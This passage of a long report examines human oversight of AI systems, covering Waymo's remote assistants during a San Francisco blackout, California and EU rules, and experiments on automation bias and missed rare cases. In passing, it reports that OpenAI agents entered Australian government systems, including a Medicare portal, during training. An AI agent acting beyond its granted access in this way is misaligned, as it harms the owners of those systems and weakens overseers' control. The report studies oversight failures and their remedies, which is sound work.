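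Waymo can share 70 assistants among several cities because cars usually request help at different times. Suppose, hypothetically, that each answer takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. If 400 cars in one city request help within the same minute at traffic lights that have lost power, the last one waits nearly three minutes, even if no car in any other city needs help.

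Waiting cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, pointed out that staff may have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. The instruction to pull over did not solve the problem, apparently because the cars still had a connection and were only waiting for a reply.

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had operated. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo at first refused to disclose the number and that a judge reprimanded the company for refusing.

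The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually and that at least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that first responders had to move.

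Waymo attributed the backlog to confirmation requests it had introduced out of caution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. It said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and not a software failure, according to Fortune (2025). The two explanations are compatible, since Waymo had a rule for dark traffic lights and staff to apply it, but too few staff for a blackout that affected so many cars.

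Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests from cars about traffic lights that are out. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. It told city officials that it had improved training for hotline staff and now sorts problems by urgency. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called a hearing on the blackout in March 2026, wanted Waymo to hire more people and be able to add staff in emergencies. Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity.

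Reducing the number of questions cars send to remote staff is a sensible fix for a blackout, when hundreds of cars send nearly the same question. It might help much less after an earthquake, when debris could block each street differently. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Koopman's argument that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

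### The rules in California and nationally

California, rather than San Francisco, has the power to regulate Waymo. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, while the commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers.

The California DMV adopted regulations on April 28, 2026. They set license and training requirements for remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, more than six months after the blackout.

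Companies must now report every "immobilization," in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). More than 96 percent of the blackout stops would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A shortage of remote staff could therefore delay a hundred cars for ten minutes each without appearing in these reports.

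The Public Utilities Commission's broader measure covers stops of at least two minutes when a car cannot proceed without outside help, which comes closer to measuring an overload. But Waymo still claims confidentiality for the stoppage figures in its quarterly reports, so the public may not see data on the next overload.

No federal standards govern remote assistance, and the companies that answered Markey have set different limits on what remote staff may do and accept different signal delays. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). He also planned a bill to set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delays and reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

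Companies do have to report crashes to NHTSA. They reported 927 in the year before a California legislative hearing in June 2026. California will require the same reports even if the federal requirement ends. Crash reports are useful for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, but they would not reveal a wrong answer like the one in Austin, where the car passed the bus without hitting anyone.

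The DMV can also restrict where, when and with how many cars a company operates. Under its previous regulations, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on November 5, and another had tried to pass police cars holding back traffic a day later. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Remote assistance is poorly suited to preventing such incidents, because software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one is unlikely to request help.

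### What would carry over to chatbots and agents

Waymo has succeeded in organizing oversight partly because its remote assistants answer narrow questions about a street, and their answers are usually either right or wrong. Waymo can therefore list the types of request, test its staff on recordings and measure their mistakes. An OpenAI reviewer who has to decide whether a user is dangerous may not learn the answer for months, if ever. People also ask chatbots about almost anything, so no list could cover every judgment a reviewer might have to make.

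Stopping usually makes a car safer, though not always, as the delayed ambulance shows. If a chatbot stops replying, a distressed user may be no safer. An AI agent can often pause while someone answers a question, so Waymo's method could suit agents well in that respect. But pausing does not undo earlier steps, such as copying stolen credentials, and an agent that does not treat a step as risky will not pause before taking it.

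Failures on the road are also hard to hide. Other drivers notice within minutes when a taxi is stuck at an intersection, and cameras on the Austin school bus filmed the car going past. Usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and an agent's actions may leave traces only in records nobody has read. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways six days after the company's cars entered the construction closure, while OpenAI took about two months just to discover that its agents had entered Australian government systems.

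## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of human oversight

California's rules on remote assistance cover only driverless vehicles. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, such as facial recognition and software that screens job applicants. But this requirement will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it probably would not cover most of the systems described so far.

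### What Article 14 requires of providers

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 sets requirements for the system itself, so it mainly binds the provider.

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

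The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable an overseer to do:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

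All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate," so a simple tool may need less. The second is the weakest, because a provider could arguably meet it with an on-screen warning, and people can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The last is stricter than it looks because the system must halt in a safe state, which a driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance has not done.

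The final paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognize faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 percent of false matches, but if the second person simply agrees with the first, both will confirm 10 percent.

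The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because police and border authorities are likely users of this technology and their mistakes can deprive people of their freedom. When police search recorded footage, a weaker safeguard still bars them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

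### What Article 26 requires of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The advisory group for Britain's 2020 exam grades would not have met this requirement because it had no such authority.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

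In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* points out that no provision explicitly tells deployers to oversee the system. Read literally, Article 26 only specifies who should oversee it if anyone does. The paper rejects that reading because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and the deployer must follow those instructions. This argument is convincing when the instructions are complete. If a provider leaves the measures out, the deployer's duty rests on the Act's general purpose, which gives a company more room to dispute the duty.

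### When the duties apply

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for listed sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they delayed the articles mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

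Many older systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider has put a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. For example, a company could sell its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the tool for years. Frequent updates may end this exemption sooner for many AI products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

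The amendments also weakened a training duty that covers all AI systems, including chatbots. Companies previously had to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count, and the list of uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk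 AI systems* (2026).

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Systems that profile people never qualify. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk label just by requiring a person to check the results. Otherwise, it could escape the duty to make oversight effective by promising oversight.

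The table applies these rules to systems from the earlier cases, as if each were on the EU market. The table's entries are interpretations of the law, not official rulings.

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects bleeding on head scans | Yes | It is a medical device that would normally need an outside assessment |
| Gun detection in schools | Unclear | The closest listed use is dispatching emergency services |
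| A general chatbot | Usually not, but disputed | It depends on how the provider presents it |
| OpenAI's software for flagging violent users | Probably not | OpenAI does not run it on behalf of the police |
| Facebook's moderation software | Probably not | Moderating posts is not a listed use |
| Reddit Answers | Probably not | It is a general search tool, not one intended for diagnosis |
| A coding agent | Usually not | Writing software is not a listed use |
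| A driverless taxi | Yes, but Article 14 does not apply directly | Separate vehicle law is supposed to adopt similar requirements |

For schools, Annex III covers software that monitors students for cheating during tests, but it does not mention weapons. A gun detector might count as a system for dispatching emergency services, but its provider could still seek an exemption. The Commission's draft exempts a system that helps position firefighters in advance, because human analysts and a commander evaluate and confirm its assessment. Baltimore County's safety officials similarly validate or cancel each alert.

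Whether the flagging software is high-risk depends largely on who it is used for. Assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime is a listed use only when the system is for use by or on behalf of law enforcement. If a police force outsourced this screening to OpenAI, the software could become high-risk, although a mistaken flag could do the same harm to a user either way.

General chatbots are the hardest systems to classify. They usually fall outside the list of high-risk uses because their makers offer them for almost anything, not for a listed use such as ranking job applicants. In its draft, however, the European Commission treats high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. On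 this reading, many general chatbots could become high-risk unless their makers narrow what they offer.

The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The consultation on the draft closed on July 23, 2026, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy.

In the draft, the Commission also treats several AI agents as one hiring system if together they collect job applications, score them and rank the candidates, even if each step looks harmless. This example does not cover coding agents. Article 14 would also have done little about the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, because the article applies while a system is in use and that agent was still in training and evaluation.

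Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have other duties, which a voluntary code of practice helps them meet. Under the code, they are expected to decide who in the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Assigning these responsibilities does not determine who reads flagged chats.

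### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give the user reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. The user has at least six months to complain. Article 20 requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. People whose reports the platform rejected can complain too.

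Facebook's software can therefore remove a post without a person seeing it, and usually does. The law requires human involvement only if someone complains. Vargas Penagos describes this involvement as one of the Act's procedural safeguards, which help protect freedom of expression. The requirement also limits how far Meta can replace its reviewers in the EU. But "supervision" is vague, and the article does not specify how much time a person must spend on a complaint or whether software may draft the decision.

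Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is also relevant to Tumbler Ridge. It requires a company that stores information for its users to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety is likely. That threshold is lower than OpenAI's old one, and Canada's bill, as introduced, sets no threshold. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as such a service. If it does, a reviewer in the EU who suspected a planned attack would have less freedom not to report it.

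### When a human decision is really automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

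A company might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The leading ruling on this is the Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the agency could have escaped the rule by leaving the final decision to the lender.

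The court did not say how strong the reliance must be. But under its reasoning, having a person at the end of the process is a poor defense if that person rarely departs from the score. An Amsterdam appeal court had similarly found that April that Uber's staff played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating some drivers' accounts. A company that bans chatbot users could face the same argument if its reviewers approve nearly every flag without reading the conversation.

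The EDPS cites a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but often followed the rating. Where people rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS wants organizations to presume that the system is making the decision and oversee it accordingly. This is advice on good practice, not an interpretation of the law.

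The Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### No measure of whether oversight works

The main criticism of the AI Act is that it requires effective oversight without setting a standard for judging it. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch or the time a review must take. A provider can point to a stop button and a deployer to a training certificate, but neither proves that oversight has prevented harm. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave companies with unclear duties. An expert in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also notes that people may judge an AI system's decisions badly because they cannot always see how it reached them.

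*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the Commission, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a high-confidence AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove that a person made the decision, but not what the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the recommendation. The Act's minimum period for keeping logs is also six months, so the hospital might lawfully have deleted them by then.

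Defenders of the Act can reply that no single number would suit both brain scans and exam grading, and that guidance can supply the detail. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has published a guideline on Article 14, and the Commission must issue its own on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. European standards bodies are also developing technical standards for high-risk systems. A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

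This explains why the law contains no number, but it also gives the writers of the standards great influence over what "effective" will mean. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The standards could still be inadequate if they specify screens and training courses without requiring anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

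Even with good standards, oversight could differ widely between companies that obey the same law. Suppose two employers use the same software to decide pay rises. One has a manager check every decision, while the other only checks that the overall results meet a set level of parity. According to In Principle, the Act expressly requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification. An employee wrongly refused a pay rise would have a much better chance of a correction at the first company.

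## Why oversight differs from one deployment to the next

The deployments described so far have no common rule on oversight, so each operator has answered the six questions in its own way. Tumbler Ridge has its own row in the table because it was a hard test of OpenAI's procedure for ChatGPT.

| Case | Who oversees | What triggers a review | How much people see | Rule for deciding | What overseers can do | Who checks them |
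|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Trained reviewers; contractors who rate replies | Mainly software flags | A small share; no figure published | Referral criteria not fully published | Ban, escalate, alert parents, refer to police | Users can appeal bans, but nobody appeals a missed threat |
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Reviewers and investigators, then managers | A flag on the first account | Several days of violent messages | "Imminent and credible" risk | Staff could urge a report; managers decided | Nobody outside OpenAI before the attack |
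| Meta | Paid reviewers and specialists | Uncertain predictions, user reports | People made 19% of Facebook removals in the EU; share of posts seen unknown | Public standards plus internal guidance | Remove, leave up, escalate | Appeals, outside dispute bodies, the Oversight Board |
| Wikipedia | A volunteer panel for bots; no set person for AI text | A bot request, a filter or an editor's suspicion | Trial edits by bots; AI text only where someone looks | Public written policies | Block, revert, delete | Other editors, in public |
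| Reddit | Volunteer moderators; company staff | Automod, reports, suspicion | Varies by subreddit | Each subreddit's own rules, if any | Remove posts and ban members, but not remove Reddit's AI answers | Reddit's staff |
| AI agents | The user; company staff afterwards | Permission requests, alerts, searches of records | Little during a run; an unknown share of records | Mostly the user's judgment | Refuse a step, stop a run | Usually nobody; sometimes outside researchers |
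| Waymo | Certified remote assistants | A request from the car | Situations the car asks about | Narrow questions with set types of answer | Advise the car, which may reject a suggestion | Internal tests, an outside audit, regulators |

Waymo and Meta have decided the most about oversight in advance, and users of AI agents the least. Seven cases cannot prove what causes these differences, especially since several causes usually operate at once. But a deployment that went wrong without the supposed fault would be evidence against that explanation.

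### Assignment, rules and capacity

Some oversight is patchy because nobody has the job. No Wikipedia editor has to check any particular page for AI-generated text, so the work falls to a few enthusiasts. Support staff at OpenAI answered Allan Brooks's messages about his delusion without passing them to the safety team, which suggests that escalating them was not clearly anyone's task. Oversight can still fail when people are assigned to it. OpenAI had people reading Jesse Van Rootselaar's messages eight months before the shooting, and Waymo had a certified assistant looking at the school bus in Austin.

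Vague rules may explain why Meta's reviewers disagreed about the Pakistani speech, but not why several of them cleared the blasphemy post, which the internal guidance clearly covered. Nor do they explain why the Austin assistant got a narrow factual question wrong. At Tumbler Ridge, the rule may have been too narrow rather than too vague, and reviewers who consistently apply a rule that is too narrow will keep making the same mistake.

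Understaffing best explains what went wrong during the San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its assistants could answer. It also explains much of the delay in cleaning up Wikipedia and in searching OpenAI's 50 petabytes of agent records. It explains other cases less well. About a dozen OpenAI employees found time to debate one account in June 2025. On r/changemyview, the researchers posted only a few comments a day and these blended in, so a larger team of moderators might have missed them too.

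### Authority, secrecy and money

Oversight can also fail when people have responsibility for a system but little power over it. Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of human control. Reddit's health moderators could not remove dangerous AI answers from their own forums. The moderators of the German wiki deleted pages one at a time while OpenAI's agents wrote more. The EDPS points out that even operators with the formal power to override a system may hesitate to use it, for fear of the consequences if the system's recommendation later proves correct.

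Wikipedia's editors are the main exception, since they stopped the AI summaries without a formal veto. Giving people more authority also doesn't always make a system safer. In Baltimore County, the harm began when a principal with no role in reviewing alerts reported one to a police officer. In Austin, a car had stopped correctly, but a human's answer sent it past the bus.

Secrecy keeps organizations from learning from each other's mistakes. Waymo and six competitors refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, so none of them can tell whether its own rate is unusual. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Britain's exam algorithm during the 2020 dispute over it. According to the EDPS, the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Openness doesn't guarantee consistency, as Wikipedia's public disagreements show. OpenAI has good reason to keep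 users' chats private, but it could publish its reviewers' error rates without revealing any conversations.

Money is probably a cause of several of these problems. A company pays for every review, but much of the harm from a missed case falls on other people. An Australian agency had to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's agent, and unpaid maintainers check code that someone else's agent wrote in minutes. OpenAI began its costly search of its agents' records only after the Hugging Face hack had become an international embarrassment. Waymo has stronger reasons to pay for oversight in advance, because everyone can see a stalled taxi and California can restrict its permit. Yet Waymo was also short of staff on the day of the blackout. Staffing for an ordinary day saves money, so even a well-run system may lack people when many things go wrong at once.

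None of these six causes fully explains the errors made by trained people who had a clear question, enough time and the power to answer. Experiments on overseers provide better evidence about those errors.

### How people respond to wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experienced radiologists did better than beginners but still showed automation bias.

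The effect is often much smaller. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent.

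Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct AI advice. An overseer who distrusts the AI can therefore do as much damage as one who trusts it too much. Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' training may have contributed to this difference, but they were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice images right against the public's 52 percent, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

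The design of the task also affects how well people catch errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The study randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right, whether participants had to correct the errors they marked, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. People who had to make corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor, and people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

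Users may approve an AI agent's permission requests too readily, because approving usually takes one click, while refusing means they have to work out an alternative. Paying for more reviewers gives each of them more time, but a bonus for accuracy may achieve little if approving is still the easiest choice.

Showing reviewers arguments on both sides may help them decide correctly when the AI is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Some received no help, some saw one suggested legal category with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several categories. When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the right category more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion led to faster decisions when it was correct, which is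 presumably why a busy company would prefer it.

Many laboratory studies probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas several of the studies that found the bias paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The mammography experiment is an important exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools but seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. If so, the same reviewer could be more careful at one company than at another.

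### Why people miss rare cases

Automation bias arises when software gives a wrong answer. Even without misleading advice, reviewers can miss something because it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 with people searching images for particular objects. People missed a larger share of the objects when the objects were rarer.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening. They added them slowly enough that only about 1 percent of all cases in that period showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the images showed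 cancer, and missed 12 percent of the cancers.

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so these cancers were visible and the radiologists knew how to recognize them. The number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were taking part in a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that people would, if anything, try harder when the patients seemed real.

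Real threats could easily be rarer among flagged chats than cancers were in that clinic. In the earlier ChatGPT example with invented numbers, first reviewers recognized about 86 of the 90 flagged threats. If they missed 30 percent instead, as the radiologists did, they would pass on only 63. Reading a chat differs from searching an image, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A stricter flagging threshold might keep reviewers more alert, but it would leave more threats unflagged.

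Telling people to be thorough is unlikely to solve this. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed to eliminate the effect: using eye trackers to show people which parts of an image they had not looked at, forcing them to wait before answering, and splitting the image in half. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results. Planting extra targets helps, as the paper confirmed, but mainly in finding targets that resemble the planted ones.

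Recent work suggests that boredom may be a large part of the problem. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls more than 1,400 times. The T appeared in 10 percent of the searches for one group and 50 percent for the other. After one in four searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the groups. If that holds for professional reviewers, employers could reduce misses by changing shifts and tasks, although searching for letters online is very different from reading violent messages all day.

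### When a person and an AI system work together

An overseer also has to know when to trust the system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. People assisted by AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

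The average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment that used the same design for several tasks, people working alone classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

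That analysis mostly covers older AI systems, and its main finding already looked less certain for the newest studies in it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. However, the same team's October 2026 update, which covers only generative AI, again found a loss (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew on 420 papers, almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35.

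The second figure is less secure because it comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked only small samples. Still, the results of two largely separate sets of studies agree in direction. In the newer set, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this division of work may not be the cause.

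Given these experiments, Meta's plan to replace most human review looks more reasonable, at least for posts where its models are more accurate than people. Having a person review those posts as well could add mistakes. But the experiments mostly measure performance on ordinary tasks, and an overseer may be there to catch rare disasters that barely change an average. Accuracy scores also don't measure a person's ability to hear an appeal or decide that the rule itself is unfair.

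### What oversight policies assume

Lawmakers have often required a human overseer without asking whether people can do the job. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful."

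Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the protection that human oversight policies promise, and that the promise makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. When an algorithm fails, the blame can fall on a low-level employee instead of the people who bought or built it. In London, police officers overseeing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode release recommendations from software that estimates defendants' risk, and detained people instead.

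The first flaw is real, but Green overstates it. Green's own review mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the West Point cadets seldom followed bad advice. Human oversight works in some settings but not others, so a law that only requires a person to be present will produce uneven results.

### What better organization could remove

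Some of the inconsistency is organizational and can't be explained by limits on human attention. OpenAI took nearly four weeks to warn Services Australia after discovering the Medicare breach. In other cases, a complaint reaches the wrong department, or a moderator cannot report a dangerous answer. Someone could decide in advance how to handle each of these situations.

Lapses of attention are harder to eliminate. Two equally competent reviewers may reach different decisions because one is tired or has just seen 500 harmless chats in a row. Better working conditions and interfaces should reduce such lapses, but the experiments give no reason to expect them to disappear. An organization that assumes its reviewers catch everything will be surprised by failures it could have predicted.

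Other disagreements are moral and would remain even if every reviewer were rested and well informed. For example, reviewers can disagree about how many innocent users OpenAI should report to the police to prevent one attack. A reviewer who cares more about privacy and one who cares more about safety can read the same messages, agree on every fact and still give different answers. A company can make outcomes consistent by choosing one answer and applying it to everyone, but its choice does not show that the other answers are wrong.

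A single dispute can involve all of this. Time and expertise seem to have resolved part of the disagreement about the Pakistani speech, since Meta's specialists and the Oversight Board reached the same answer. But the Digital Rights Foundation knew Pakistani politics well and still wanted the video removed, so extra training for reviewers would not have changed its mind.

Variation in oversight is not always a fault. Reddit's users can choose among communities with different rules on AI art. Differences between reviewers matter much more when a company decides whether to report someone to the police, because that person can't choose which reviewer or rules apply.

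### The case for deciding as one goes

The best argument for ad hoc oversight is that nobody can write a good rule for a harm they have not yet seen. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI, its investigators were not looking for his kind of problem. A perfectly consistent team would have ignored him every time, but an employee free to take an unfamiliar complaint seriously might have helped.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly argues that language models that moderate by written rules still need people to handle what comes next, because "AI can only look backward." Green describes an older version of the problem among judges, teachers and social workers. They have to treat everyone alike, which favors fixed rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances, which requires discretion, and no formula gives the right balance.

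Rules written early can also lock in the wrong procedure. Waymo's confirmation requests were a sensible precaution when its fleet was small, but they helped cause the San Francisco backlog once the fleet was large. Wikipedia's approval process was written for simple bots and fits AI agents badly. By contrast, Wikipedia's editors dealt with AI-written text for several years before they banned it.

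Users of AI agents can make the same defense. The Microsoft researchers found that developers aimed for what Dhanorkar and colleagues call "efficient, not perfect, oversight" and worked out their habits as the tools changed. A company that set a detailed review procedure in mid-2025 would have designed it for the small tasks agents handled then.

Discretion also has drawbacks. Green cites evidence that judges were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score. Someone who decides case by case may also leave nothing for the next person to learn from. OpenAI published nothing about its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account until after the attack.

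The defense is also limited, because it justifies leaving room for judgment about what to do but gives much less reason to leave open who should decide or who will review the decision afterwards. OpenAI only needed to decide in advance who reads a serious complaint that fits no existing category, which it could have done without foreseeing that a chatbot might convince a man he had discovered a world-changing formula.

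## What systematic oversight would require

Systematic oversight would require many short rules, written before anyone needs them, and a way to check how well people follow them. One rule might say who reads an unfamiliar complaint. Most of the parts of such a system already exist somewhere, but none of the deployments clearly has all of them. Waymo certifies its remote staff, Meta's users can appeal, and Wikipedia's editors keep public records of their decisions about bots.

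### The parts, in order

A company whose software flags dangerous chatbot conversations, for example, would start by naming who reads the flags on each shift, who decides whether to call the police, and who stands in when that person is asleep. Customer support also needs a named person to contact, so that a message like Allan Brooks's reaches someone who can act on it.

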